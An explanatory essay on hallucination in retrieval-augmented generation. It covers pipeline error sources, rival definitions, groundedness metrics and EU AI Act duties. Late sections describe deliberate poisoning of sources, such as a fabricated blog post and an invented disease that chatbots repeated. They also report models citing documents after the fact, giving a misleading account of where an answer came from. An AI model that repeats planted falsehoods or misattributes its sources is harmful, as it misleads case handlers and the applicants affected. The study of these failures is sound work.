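# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation as a safety and fundamental-rights risk

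## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and where can an error enter it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents. The system searches the collection for passages relevant to the question and gives the best of them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field, call it the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it did not learn in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. The answers often include references and can look like careful summaries of the documents. Yet the model can still write things that the documents do not contain, which most people call hallucination. When the reader is a doctor, an asylum officer or a benefits clerk, a mistake usually harms someone other than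 the reader.

### What the language model does

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities come from the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model predicted its training text well. Given the words "The deadline for an appeal is", a model might assign fairly high probabilities to "30 days", "60 days" and "one month", because all three are common in official documents, and it would continue the sentence without looking up the actual deadline.

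A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so the information it absorbed can be incomplete, wrong or out of date. An organisation can train the model further on its own documents, but Tang and colleagues list three drawbacks. Further training requires access to the parameters, which many vendors do not give, its cost grows with the amount of data, and it can damage the model's existing abilities. A model working from its parameters alone also cannot point to the passage its answer came from, even when the answer is correct.

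Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and joined a search component to BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. In one version of their system, the probability of producing an answer y to a question x was roughly:

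p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × Π p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Here z stands for a passage, and the sum runs over the few passages that the search ranks highest. The first factor is the weight that the search component gives each passage. The product runs over the tokens of the answer, and the probability of each token depends on the question, the passage and the tokens already written. Most current systems drop the sum and paste all the passages into one prompt, but the token probabilities work as they did in 2020. A passage makes some continuations more likely but does not rule any out.

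Retrieval reduces invention but does not end it. People expected it to help because, with the right passage in the input, the correct continuation should also be the probable one, and because anyone can read the documents or replace them. Early results supported this. Lewis and colleagues asked human evaluators to compare 452 pairs of generated quiz questions, one from BART alone and one from the system with search. The evaluators judged the search-backed question more factual in 42.7% of cases and the BART question more factual in 7.1%. Zhang (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a short law-review piece about lawyers who filed invented cases, still calls the method "the most robust structural solution" to the problem.

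In 2020, Lewis and colleagues tested a retrieval-augmented system on real search queries. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time, whereas a system that could only copy text from the passages would have scored zero. They presented this as an advantage, and for a quiz it is one. But a model that can add correct information missing from its passages can also add false information, and the reader sees the same kind of sentence in both cases.

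### From documents to an answer

Suppose a benefits office gives its staff an assistant of this kind. The assistant's knowledge base, the collection it searches, holds regulations, guidance notes and internal circulars. One rule reads, "Applicants may appeal within 30 days of the decision." A case handler asks how long an applicant has to challenge a refusal and whether a late appeal is still possible. The assistant retrieves the rule and answers that the limit is 60 days and that the office accepts late appeals on medical grounds.

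Most of the steps behind that answer ran long before the user asked the question. Software extracted the text of each document and split it into passages, which engineers call chunks, because a whole regulation is too long to match against a one-line question. The crudest method cuts after a fixed number of words, with a little overlap, and can separate a sentence from the heading that explains it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at sentence or section boundaries instead, and keeping headings, dates and authorship with the text.

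A second program then turned every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and stored the embeddings in an index. When the question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the passages with the most similar lists. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, regard this search as the main decision-making component of the system, because it determines which parts of the collection the answer can draw on.

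Searching by meaning helps in the benefits office, where the case handler typed "challenge" but the rule uses "appeal". An older keyword search would not match the two. Keyword search does better with names, case numbers and codes, so many systems run both and merge the results. Often another model then compares each passage with the question and keeps only the few that match best.

The remaining passages form the retrieved context. The system puts them into a prompt with the question and an instruction, typically to answer from the passages and cite them. The model processes all of this as text to continue, so the instruction, like the passages, only shifts the probabilities of the next token. The model then generates its answer token by token.

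Tang and colleagues point out that even an accurate citation at the end of the answer does not prove that the passage produced the answer, because the citation may simply supply a source for something the model already had in its parameters. One can test this by removing the passage, or substituting one that contradicts it, and seeing whether the answer changes. If someone at the benefits office edited the rule to read 45 days and the assistant still answered 60, its answer would not depend on the passage.

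In the basic design these steps run once, in a fixed order. *SoK*, a survey of newer designs (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), notes that the model therefore cannot pause halfway through an answer to request a passage that the search missed. In agentic RAG, the model itself decides whether to search, what words to use, and when to stop. This gives it a chance to recover from a poor first search, but it can also decide wrongly and may stop before running a search it needed. In the survey's formal description, the system's working memory holds the model's own intermediate conclusions alongside the retrieved passages, so something the model invents at an early step can become material for a later one.

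### Three ways to reach the wrong deadline

At least three different faults could have produced the incorrect figure of "60 days", so a case handler who learns that the figure was wrong still does not know the cause.

The document may be wrong. Perhaps the limit used to be 60 days, the law changed, and nobody removed the old leaflet from the knowledge base. The search finds the leaflet and the model reports it correctly. This is a source error, and improving how the model reads documents will not fix it. Lewis and colleagues warned in 2020 that probably no knowledge source will ever be entirely factual. They also showed how much answers can depend on the age of the collection. They asked their system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named 68% of the 2018 office-holders correctly with the 2018 Wikipedia in its index, but only 4% with the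 2016 version. Newer agentic designs do not remove the problem, because in the systems that Tang and colleagues examined, the model chooses what to search for but cannot change what the collection contains.

The search may return the wrong passage. If the office administers several benefits and one of them does have a 60-day limit, the search may return that rule. The document is accurate and the model reports it accurately, but the rule applies to someone else's case. This is a retrieval failure, and small accidents of formatting can cause it. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those companies use and traced its errors to their source. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system missed the passage with the answer because that passage referred only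 to "the country" and didn't name the Philippines. When asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence, the system found the passage giving one defendant's eight years, but the reranking step dropped it, and the system named the other defendant, who had four years.

The model may also add something of its own. In the benefits office example as first described, the rule was correct and the search found it, but the answer departed from it twice. "60 days" contradicts the passage. The exception for medical grounds does not contradict the passage, which does not mention late appeals, but it has no basis there either. Both are unsupported claims. Leung and colleagues recorded similar cases. When they asked for a patient's past medical history, the system reported Parkinson's disease, which appeared nowhere in the retrieved text; the reference answer was that the patient had been generally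 healthy. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the system answered that it had raised nothing. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, so the system should have abstained by saying that the documents do not answer the question.

To tell these faults apart, someone has to compare the answer with the retrieved passage, the passage with the question, and the document with the law in force. The case handler can make the first comparison in a minute if the system displays the passage. The other two need someone who knows the collection and the law. Telling the faults apart matters because they need very different repairs. The office can delete an outdated leaflet in an afternoon, but a model that adds exceptions to rules needs fixing by whoever built the system.

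Faults in search and generation also combine in practice. When a search misses the needed passage, the model may abstain, give a partial answer, or invent what is missing. Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about where a company trades its shares. The documents did not contain the answer, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange". It seems arbitrary to blame only the search or only the model, because the search returned irrelevant passages and the model used them to state an unsupported answer as fact.

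Still, counting by the first thing to go wrong gives a rough idea of the proportions. Leung and colleagues checked 377 wrong answers by hand and assigned each to the earliest stage at fault:

| Earliest stage at fault | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting documents into passages | 77 | 20% |
| Search | 161 | 43% |
| Reranking | 46 | 12% |
| Writing the answer | 93 | 25% |

So three quarters of these errors began before the model started writing. I would not apply these proportions to other systems, because the pipeline was deliberately untuned and the count excluded faulty source documents. Each error was also assigned to the earliest stage that failed, which hides any cases where the model invented something after a bad search.

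In a follow-up experiment, the team changed how the system split documents and passed more passages to the model. Wrong answers on the English questions fell from 832 to 534. However, the number that the team's automatic classifier attributed to the writing stage went from 272 to 288, raising their share from a third to more than half. The classifier agreed with human annotators about the stage only 57.8% of the time, but the pattern makes sense, because better search removes the errors that search causes but not those the model makes when it has adequate passages.

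### Provider, deployer, high-risk system, fundamental rights

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, provides useful terms for describing who is responsible for such an assistant and whom it can hurt. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person using a system under its own authority, except for private use. If a software company sells the assistant to a benefits office under the company's own brand, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. An office that commissions the assistant and runs it under the office's name is both. High-risk systems are those subject to the Act's strictest duties. Some are high-risk because of their role in products that EU safety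 law already regulates, others because of their intended use. *Annex III* of the Act lists those uses, which include evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits, helping authorities examine asylum applications, assessing the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, and helping courts research facts and law. Two very similar tools can be classified differently because their intended uses differ. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits is high-risk, while one that only supplies facts for the handler to review, such as the applicant's age, is exempt.

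Fundamental rights are the basic entitlements that every person can hold public authorities to. The Act ties the term to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose subjects include human dignity, personal data, equal treatment, asylum, social security and access to an effective remedy before a court. An applicant who trusts the 60-day answer and appeals on day 45 misses the deadline by 15 days and may lose the chance to have anyone review the refusal.

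## What counts as a hallucination when an answer is meant to rest on documents?

When an answer is meant to rest on documents, a hallucination is a claim that the retrieved passages contradict or do not establish. A true claim can therefore be a hallucination if the passages do not support it, while a false claim copied correctly from an outdated leaflet that was retrieved is not one. Many papers use the word differently, so two teams can agree about every sentence in an answer and still report different numbers of hallucinations.

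Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason in *RT4CHART* for judging answers against the retrieved context. If a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority support, the answer should come from the company's policy, because such details differ between plans and change over time. Anyone can also check such an answer by reading the retrieved documents.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

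Most answers mix supported and unsupported statements, so evaluators first split them into claims. Yu and colleagues use a language model for this. They give it the answer but not the context, so the context cannot influence how it words the claims. Each claim must make sense alone and keep the answer's negations, quantities, dates and words like "may". A checker then labels each claim as entailed (it follows from the context), contradicted, or baseless (the context neither supports nor contradicts it).

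One worked example is an answer about a free trial. According to the passages, the trial lasts 14 days and is open only to new users, who must verify their identity. Eligible users may request one seven-day extension, which applies only to the free-trial plan.

| Claim in the answer | Label |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted |
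| The free trial lasts 14 days | Entailed |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension of the trial | Entailed, by combining three sentences |
| The trial includes priority email support | Baseless |

Groundedness, which many papers call faithfulness, is the share of claims that the context supports:

groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

Here it is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The benefits-office answer scores 0 ÷ 2, or 0%, because its 60-day limit counts as contradicted and its medical exception counts as baseless.

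The formula ignores how serious each error is, so a wrong deadline counts as much as a wrong office address. If the assistant had also written that applicants may appeal a refusal, the score would have risen from 0 to one third, even though both errors remained. An abstention contains no claims about the rule, so the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, and evaluators have to decide separately how to treat abstentions.

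Identifying hallucinations also requires a standard for when a passage supports a claim. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test that most people can apply without training in logic. A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s", where P is the set of source passages the system provides with the statement.

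Before applying the test, the evaluator rewrites the statement so that it makes sense on its own. If the case handler asks how long an applicant has to appeal and the assistant replies "60 days", the statement to test is "An applicant may appeal within 60 days of the decision". The evaluator also specifies the time at which the statement is to be interpreted, because a sentence such as "the limit changed last year" means different things in different years. If nobody can tell what the statement means, it fails without being checked against the source.

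The phrase "with a chosen level of confidence" leaves room for disagreement. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators differ in cultural background and expertise, and they had five people judge each example.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The oldest of the common distinctions comes from research on summarising news. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the article, and divided hallucinations by where the material came from. In an intrinsic hallucination, the model misuses material from the document. One article named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a summary called him a "former London mayor". In an extrinsic hallucination, the model adds something not in the document, such as the first name "Nigel" for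 a politician called Zac Goldsmith.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defines them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. Some errors therefore change class. According to Maynez and colleagues, the article did not confirm whether Khan had ever been mayor. If it did not rule that out either, the error would be extrinsic under the survey's definition.

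The 60-day limit contradicts the rule, so it is intrinsic under the 2022 definition wherever the number came from. Under the 2020 definition, the error is intrinsic if the model took "60" from a rule about another benefit elsewhere in the context, and arguably extrinsic if the number came from the model's parameters.

Later papers define extrinsic hallucination in different ways. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as output that neither the source nor external knowledge can verify. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that no accessible source can verify the added information. Under these definitions, a fact that is missing from the context but easy to look up is no longer an extrinsic hallucination. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025)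 keeps the older sense, in which extrinsic content is often accurate. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines extrinsic text as text that the context neither supports nor refutes and that is also inconsistent with the training data.

In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mala, Gezici and Giannotti use "intrinsic" for any departure from the context and "extrinsic" for contradictions of established facts. Under these definitions, the invented exception for medical grounds is intrinsic, although Ji and colleagues would call it extrinsic. Readers should check how a RAG paper defines either word before comparing its figures with those of other papers.

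### Conflict and baseless information

The categories of RAGTruth avoid much of this confusion, because their names describe the relation to the context. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected nearly 18,000 answers, business descriptions and news summaries from six language models, and had annotators mark the hallucinated words. The annotators sorted each marked stretch, or span, into one of four types:

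- **Evident conflict** directly contradicts the context, often with a wrong name or number. The 60-day limit belongs here.
- **Subtle conflict** changes the meaning, often by replacing a term with one of different force. An example would be "applicants must appeal" where the rule has "may".
- **Evident baseless information** has no support in the context. The exception for medical grounds belongs here.
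- **Subtle baseless information** goes beyond the context with inferred details, opinions or common assumptions, such as a remark that the office is usually understanding about illness.

The annotators applied these categories strictly. One passage recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy for good pictures, and between weeks 24 and 30 for the best ones. A model advised booking "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". It had given the passage's range for good pictures as the range for the best ones, and the annotators labelled this "evident conflict".

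Contradictions are easier to recognise than additions, but counting only contradictions would miss most of the hallucinated text. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) counted the characters under each label in RAGTruth and found that baseless information made up about 93% of the hallucinated text in the question-answering data and about 66% in the summaries.

### Support or truth

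As people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, "hallucination" increasingly came to mean falsehood. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) noted that recent work on language models used the word only for non-factual statements and unverifiable inventions. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, still describe hallucination as "stating incorrect 'facts' with high confidence". That definition is sensible for a chatbot with no documents, since there is no context to compare its answer with.

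Huang and colleagues tried to accommodate both uses by defining two types of hallucination. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the real world or cannot be verified against it. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the context, or the model's own reasoning. In one of their examples, the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but the model ignored the instruction. In another, a model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 but wrongly concludes that x = 3. Only departures from the context match the definition used here, so a "faithfulness" figure that covers all three kinds of departure measures more than groundedness.

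People still mix the two ideas. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucinations as factually incorrect answers, but its "factuality classifier" estimates whether an answer is consistent with the retrieved context. Such a classifier would pass an answer that repeats an error in the source, yet an office buying the tool could easily believe that it checks answers against the law.

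### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies four of these definitions to harder cases. "Yes" means that the case counts as a hallucination or, for Rashkin and colleagues, that the statement fails their test. "Open" means that the definition's wording does not settle the case. Some entries extend a definition's wording to a case that the original paper does not discuss.

| Case | Maynez and colleagues | Rashkin and colleagues | Niu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
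|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion that follows from the passage | No | No | No | Only if false |
| Plausible guess based on the passage | Yes | Yes | Yes, as subtle baseless information | Only if false |
| True fact from general knowledge | Yes, but acceptable | Yes | Yes, with a special tag | No |
| Claim that repeats one of two conflicting passages | Open | No, if the system provides only that passage | Open | Only if false |
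| Answer to a question that the context cannot answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if false |
| Misleading omission | No | Yes | Open | Open |
| Supported claim with the wrong passage cited | No | Yes | No | No |

**Reasonable inference.** Maynez and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the document, and Rashkin and colleagues allow reasoning with dates and sums. For example, a reader who has George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album can work out that he was 25 when it appeared. But even arithmetic can involve assumptions. To add up three films' running times and get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, a reader must know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions. If a decision is dated 1 March, a 30-day limit ends on 30 or 31 March, depending on whether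 the first day counts.

Guesses from a document's silence are more dangerous because they are easily mistaken for what the document says. The benefits rule mentions no exceptions, so an assistant might tell the case handler that the office rejects all late appeals, which the rule does not establish. The assistant could safely say instead that the retrieved rule mentions no exception. Niu and colleagues found the same error in restaurant data, where some models took an empty field to mean "no". They labelled these cases "evident baseless information" and tagged them so that others could exclude them. Here, an inference counts as supported if a careful reader could derive it from the passage, and as unsupported if the passage merely makes it likely.

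**Common knowledge.** Maynez and colleagues argued for accepting correct details that the source doesn't contain, since a good summary often draws on its writer's background knowledge. One model in their study correctly added "2016" to a summary about the London election, though the article never gave the year. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found, meaning details the source doesn't support, were wrong, which weakens their case. Those models were small by present standards, and the share could be very different for a current model. Niu and colleagues counted all unsupported details as hallucinations, partly because a model's stored knowledge goes out of date, and tagged the ones that might be true so that others could treat them differently.

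How much hallucination is acceptable depends on the use. Ji and colleagues report that researchers tolerate very little in summaries and more in open conversation, where an engaging reply also matters. An assistant that answers questions about benefit rules seems much closer to summarization.

Every reader needs some background knowledge, though. Even the Harrison example requires knowing that "his" in "his debut solo album" refers to Harrison. It seems reasonable to let the evaluator use general knowledge to understand a passage, but not to supply a fact that the passage lacks. If the assistant names the tribunal that hears appeals and no passage does, that claim is unsupported even if the name is right.

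**Conflicting passages.** *EvidentialRAG* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the model's memory and the evidence from conflicts between two retrieved passages. The first kind is simple under a context-based definition, because the context prevails, but the second is harder. Suppose the search returns both the current rule, which gives applicants 30 days, and the old leaflet, which gives them 60. "According to the leaflet, applicants have 60 days" is accurate, so a system that cites only the leaflet passes the test of Rashkin and colleagues. Yu and colleagues first check sections of the context separately and let a contradiction in one outweigh support in another, although a second check against the full context can change the label.

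Under the definition used here, an answer that gives only the 60-day limit is unsupported, because a context containing two incompatible limits establishes neither. An answer that gives only the 30-day limit is also unsupported, unless something in the context shows which document is current. The supported answer reports both limits and the source of each.

**A question the context cannot answer.** If no passage gives a deadline, any deadline in the answer is unsupported, even if it happens to be correct. Scoring answers one at a time can hide this failure, because a model that always answers does well whenever the evidence is there. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, therefore define faithfulness over pairs. They put the same question to a model twice, once with a sufficient context c⁺ and once with a context c⁻ from which they have removed or blurred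 the key information. If y⁺ and y⁻ are the two responses, then:

over-answering = P(y⁻ is an answer)

over-abstention = P(y⁺ is an abstention)

strict pairwise accuracy = P(y⁺ is correct and y⁻ is an abstention)

They call a correct y⁻ "internal knowledge leakage", because the model must have found the answer somewhere other than the context.

Scoring models on pairs can change which one ranks highest. Of the 39 models tested, Qwen3.6-27B in its reasoning mode had the highest average accuracy with sufficient context, at 81%. But it abstained in 43% of cases when the evidence was missing, and handled both halves of the pair correctly 34% of the time. The best model on that last measure reached 64%. Although all the models had instructions to answer only from the context, 35 of them leaned towards over-answering.

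The pairwise definition also stretches the idea of faithfulness to cover over-abstention. An assistant that refuses to give the deadline even though it has the rule has made a serious error, but it has not asserted anything unsupported, so counting the error as hallucination would be confusing.

**Misleading omission.** Suppose the rule continues, "or within 10 days if the applicant is in detention", and the assistant tells a case handler only that applicants have 30 days. The answer may still score 100% for groundedness, because the rule does contain a 30-day limit. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to fail any output that misrepresents its source by leaving out important context. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* likewise includes omitting crucial details among the forms an intrinsic hallucination can take. The categories of Niu and colleagues could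 perhaps cover this answer as a subtle conflict, since the missing clause changes the meaning, but their annotators mark words in the answer, and the problem here is missing words.

Reading a claim literally catches some omissions. "Applicants have 30 days" covers all applicants, which the rule contradicts. But if the assistant gives the correct deadline and doesn't mention that the appeal must be in writing, it has made no unsupported claim. So an omission counts as a hallucination here only when it leaves a sentence that claims more than the context supports. Other harmful omissions are failures of completeness, which need a separate check.

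A misgrounded citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system asked for the capital of Germany. The system retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If it answers "Berlin" and cites the second document, the citation is misgrounded, even though the first document supports the answer. A checker that compares claims with all the retrieved documents will miss this error, so each citation also needs to be checked against the document it names.

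Tang and colleagues warned that a model may answer from its parameters and then cite a document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. For a citation to be faithful in their sense, the document must be in the retrieved context, support the statement, and have causally affected it. Their "faithfulness" is stricter than groundedness, which has no causal condition. A correct citation added afterwards is not a hallucination under any of the four definitions in the table, but it can still give the reader too much confidence.

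Researchers tested for this problem by taking short phrases that Command R+, a model built for RAG, had supported with citations. They pasted each phrase into another document, where it had no factual context, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The paper's abstract describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, but this figure comes from one model and deliberately altered documents, so it is not a general rate of bad citations.

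### What a "hallucination rate" depends on

These disagreements affect any published hallucination rate. The rate falls if evaluators accept true additions and rises if they count misleading omissions. A rate based on truth can also change when the law changes, even if the documents and answers stay the same.

The hallucination rate also depends on whether claims or answers are counted. If 20 answers contain five claims each and 10 of the 100 claims are unsupported, groundedness is 90%. Half the answers contain a hallucination if the unsupported claims are spread across 10 answers, but only a tenth do if they all fall in two. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts by answer and treats an answer as hallucinated if annotators marked anything in it, however short. This suits a reader who needs the entire answer to be safe, but it counts an answer with one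 wrong word the same as one with a page of invented text.

Counting hallucinated spans of text instead of responses that contain a hallucination can reverse a ranking of models. Niu and colleagues gave each model the same 2,965 tasks. GPT-4 produced slightly more responses with a hallucination than GPT-3.5 (406 against 401) but fewer hallucinated spans (485 against 533). The two models are from 2023 and the gaps are small, but a vendor could have truthfully advertised either one as hallucinating less.

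What gets counted as a hallucination also depends on the annotators. In the original RAGTruth work, two people labelled each response independently and agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination. Yu and colleagues report that re-annotating 408 of those responses raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. They attribute the increase to hallucinations the first annotators missed. Some of it may also come from stricter criteria for what to mark, and the totals alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

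Anyone quoting a hallucination rate should state whether it measures support from the documents or truth, whether it counts answers, claims or spans of text, and how the evaluators treated abstentions and true statements that aren't in the documents. Without those details, "5%" could mean that one claim in 20 is wrong. If each answer contains 10 claims, up to half of the answers could then include an error.

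## How does an unsupported claim differ from an ordinary mistake?

An ordinary mistake is a false claim, while an unsupported claim is one that the retrieved passages do not establish, whether or not it is true. The difference affects who can notice an error and how they can repair it, but it does not make the error any worse for the person who acts on it.

### Support and truth

A claim can be supported or unsupported by the retrieved documents, and it can be true or false, which gives four combinations. Suppose the law gives applicants 30 days to appeal, and a case handler at the benefits office asks the assistant for the deadline.

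| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The search returns the current rule, and the assistant answers "30 days". | The search returns only the outdated leaflet, and the assistant answers "60 days". This is a source error. |
| **Unsupported** | No retrieved passage gives a deadline, and the assistant answers "30 days". It is right by luck. | The search returns the current rule, and the assistant answers "60 days". |

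The two false answers are word for word the same, so the case handler has to read the passage to tell them apart.

"Luck" here means only that the answer did not depend on the documents. The model may have learned the 30-day limit in training and repeat it quite reliably. But if the law changes and the office updates its documents, the model may still give the old limit.

Some researchers subdivide unsupported claims. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) presents a labelling scheme for summaries that separates sentences supported by outside knowledge from fabricated ones. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes refuted claims from "ungrounded" ones. This distinction helps the case handler because a passage that refutes "60 days" also gives her the right figure, whereas she has no such passage to consult when a claim is ungrounded.

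Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, are often correct without being fully supported by the pages they cite. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports on 1,609 overviews that answered factual test questions. About 91% contained the right answer, but only 39% were right and had every claim backed by the cited pages. On 158 questions that the company Oumi tested before and after Google changed its model, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

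Oumi sells technology for building this kind of checker. It could see only the text fragments that Google cited, so some "unsupported" claims may have been supported by other text available to Google's model. Google also objected that the test questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong. The figures are also not enough to fill in the four-way table, because Oumi checked every claim for support but checked only the answer to the question for truth.

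### Planted documents

Most source errors are accidents, like the forgotten leaflet, but some are deliberate. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes how the journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google's search listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited his victory. The claim was false, but it was supported because the system had reported its source correctly.

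Planting a false claim in a system's sources is a security problem, because an adversary chooses the falsehood and perhaps whom it will mislead. Making the model read the retrieved passages more accurately does not help, and a check of the answer against those passages will approve the planted claim. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation of the knowledge base as an attack and recommends defences at every stage from the query to monitoring of the whole system. For a benefits office, the obvious precautions are to control who can add documents and to record where each one came from. A system that searches the open web has much less control over who writes its sources.

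It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot retrieved a planted falsehood or learned it in training. In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team posted blog entries and two papers about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that several chatbots were describing it as real by April. The team wanted to study training data as well as search. If a chatbot retrieved one of the papers and repeated it, the result might count as a source error, but if the model had learned of the condition in training and no retrieved passage mentioned it, the claim was unsupported.

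Even the retrieval case is complicated, because at least one paper stated that its entire contents were made up. A careful reader who saw that statement could not conclude from the paper that the disease exists, but a system that retrieved only another part of the paper would not have had that warning. The preprint server later removed both papers, which keeps future searches from finding them there but does not affect models already trained on them.

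### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose an office tests two assistants on 1,000 claims each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | 930 | 860 |
| Supported and false | 60 | 5 |
| Unsupported and true | 5 | 75 |
| Unsupported and false | 5 | 60 |
| **Accuracy** | **93.5%** | **93.5%** |
| **Groundedness** | **99%** | **86.5%** |

Both systems make 65 false claims, so an office that looks only at accuracy would think them equally good. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give a formula that separates what the single score combines:

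P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

For system A this is 0.99 × 0.939 + 0.01 × 0.5, and for system B it is 0.865 × 0.994 + 0.135 × 0.556. Both come to 0.935. About 6% of A's supported claims are wrong, which points to bad documents. B's documents seem excellent, but B often makes claims they don't support, and almost half of those claims are wrong.

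The two systems therefore need different repairs. If staff correct the documents behind A's 60 source errors, and A reports the new text as faithfully as it did the old, its accuracy will rise to 99.5%. Correcting B's source documents would raise its accuracy to only 94%. Deleting every unsupported claim would leave B with 865 claims, 99.4% of them true, but the office would lose 75 true claims. The same deletion would raise A's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

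Groundedness can also be misleading. System A looks safer because it scores 99%, but a case handler who checked every claim against the passages without error would catch only 5 of its 65 false claims. She would catch 60 in system B. An office with diligent staff and no legal expert might reasonably prefer B, while one that can keep its documents in order should prefer A.

### What changes in practice

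Correcting a document won't fix an unsupported claim. Deleting the old leaflet fixes a source error, but when the assistant answers "60 days" despite being given the current rule, the document is already right. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, a philosophical study of generative AI in science, Rathkopf (2025) argues that engineers can't trace such an error to a faulty part of the model, because it is unclear whether individual parameters represent anything.

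Developers can still make such errors rarer. Rathkopf describes how the developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein shapes, used additional training to greatly reduce its invented structures. Some remained, so the system also attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction. But nobody can correct a single invented structure the way a clerk corrects a leaflet.

People can detect an unsupported claim without knowing the truth. *WinSyn* (2026), a method for testing companies' question-answering systems, gives a checking model the question, the answer and the retrieved passages, but no correct answer. The checker's instructions count common knowledge as supported, so it needs some outside knowledge. Still, an office could run this check on a question nobody has researched, while finding a source error would require someone to look up the law.

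The drawback is that the check detects missing support, which is a poor indicator of falsehood. Of the 135 claims it would flag from system B, 75 are true. A case handler who looks up all 135 may well lose patience before finishing.

An unsupported claim may also carry a citation that gives it false authority. The Miami Herald article describes an AI Overview that said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened in 1986. The answer linked to a Facebook page that did not give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Few people would open all three before believing the answer. *Reliability by design* (Dantart, 2026), a study of AI-drafted legal texts in Spain, argues that a hallucination differs from human error because it also fabricates the source of authority. Retrieval makes invented sources much rarer, but AI systems still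 misuse real ones, and polished prose makes the misuse harder to spot.

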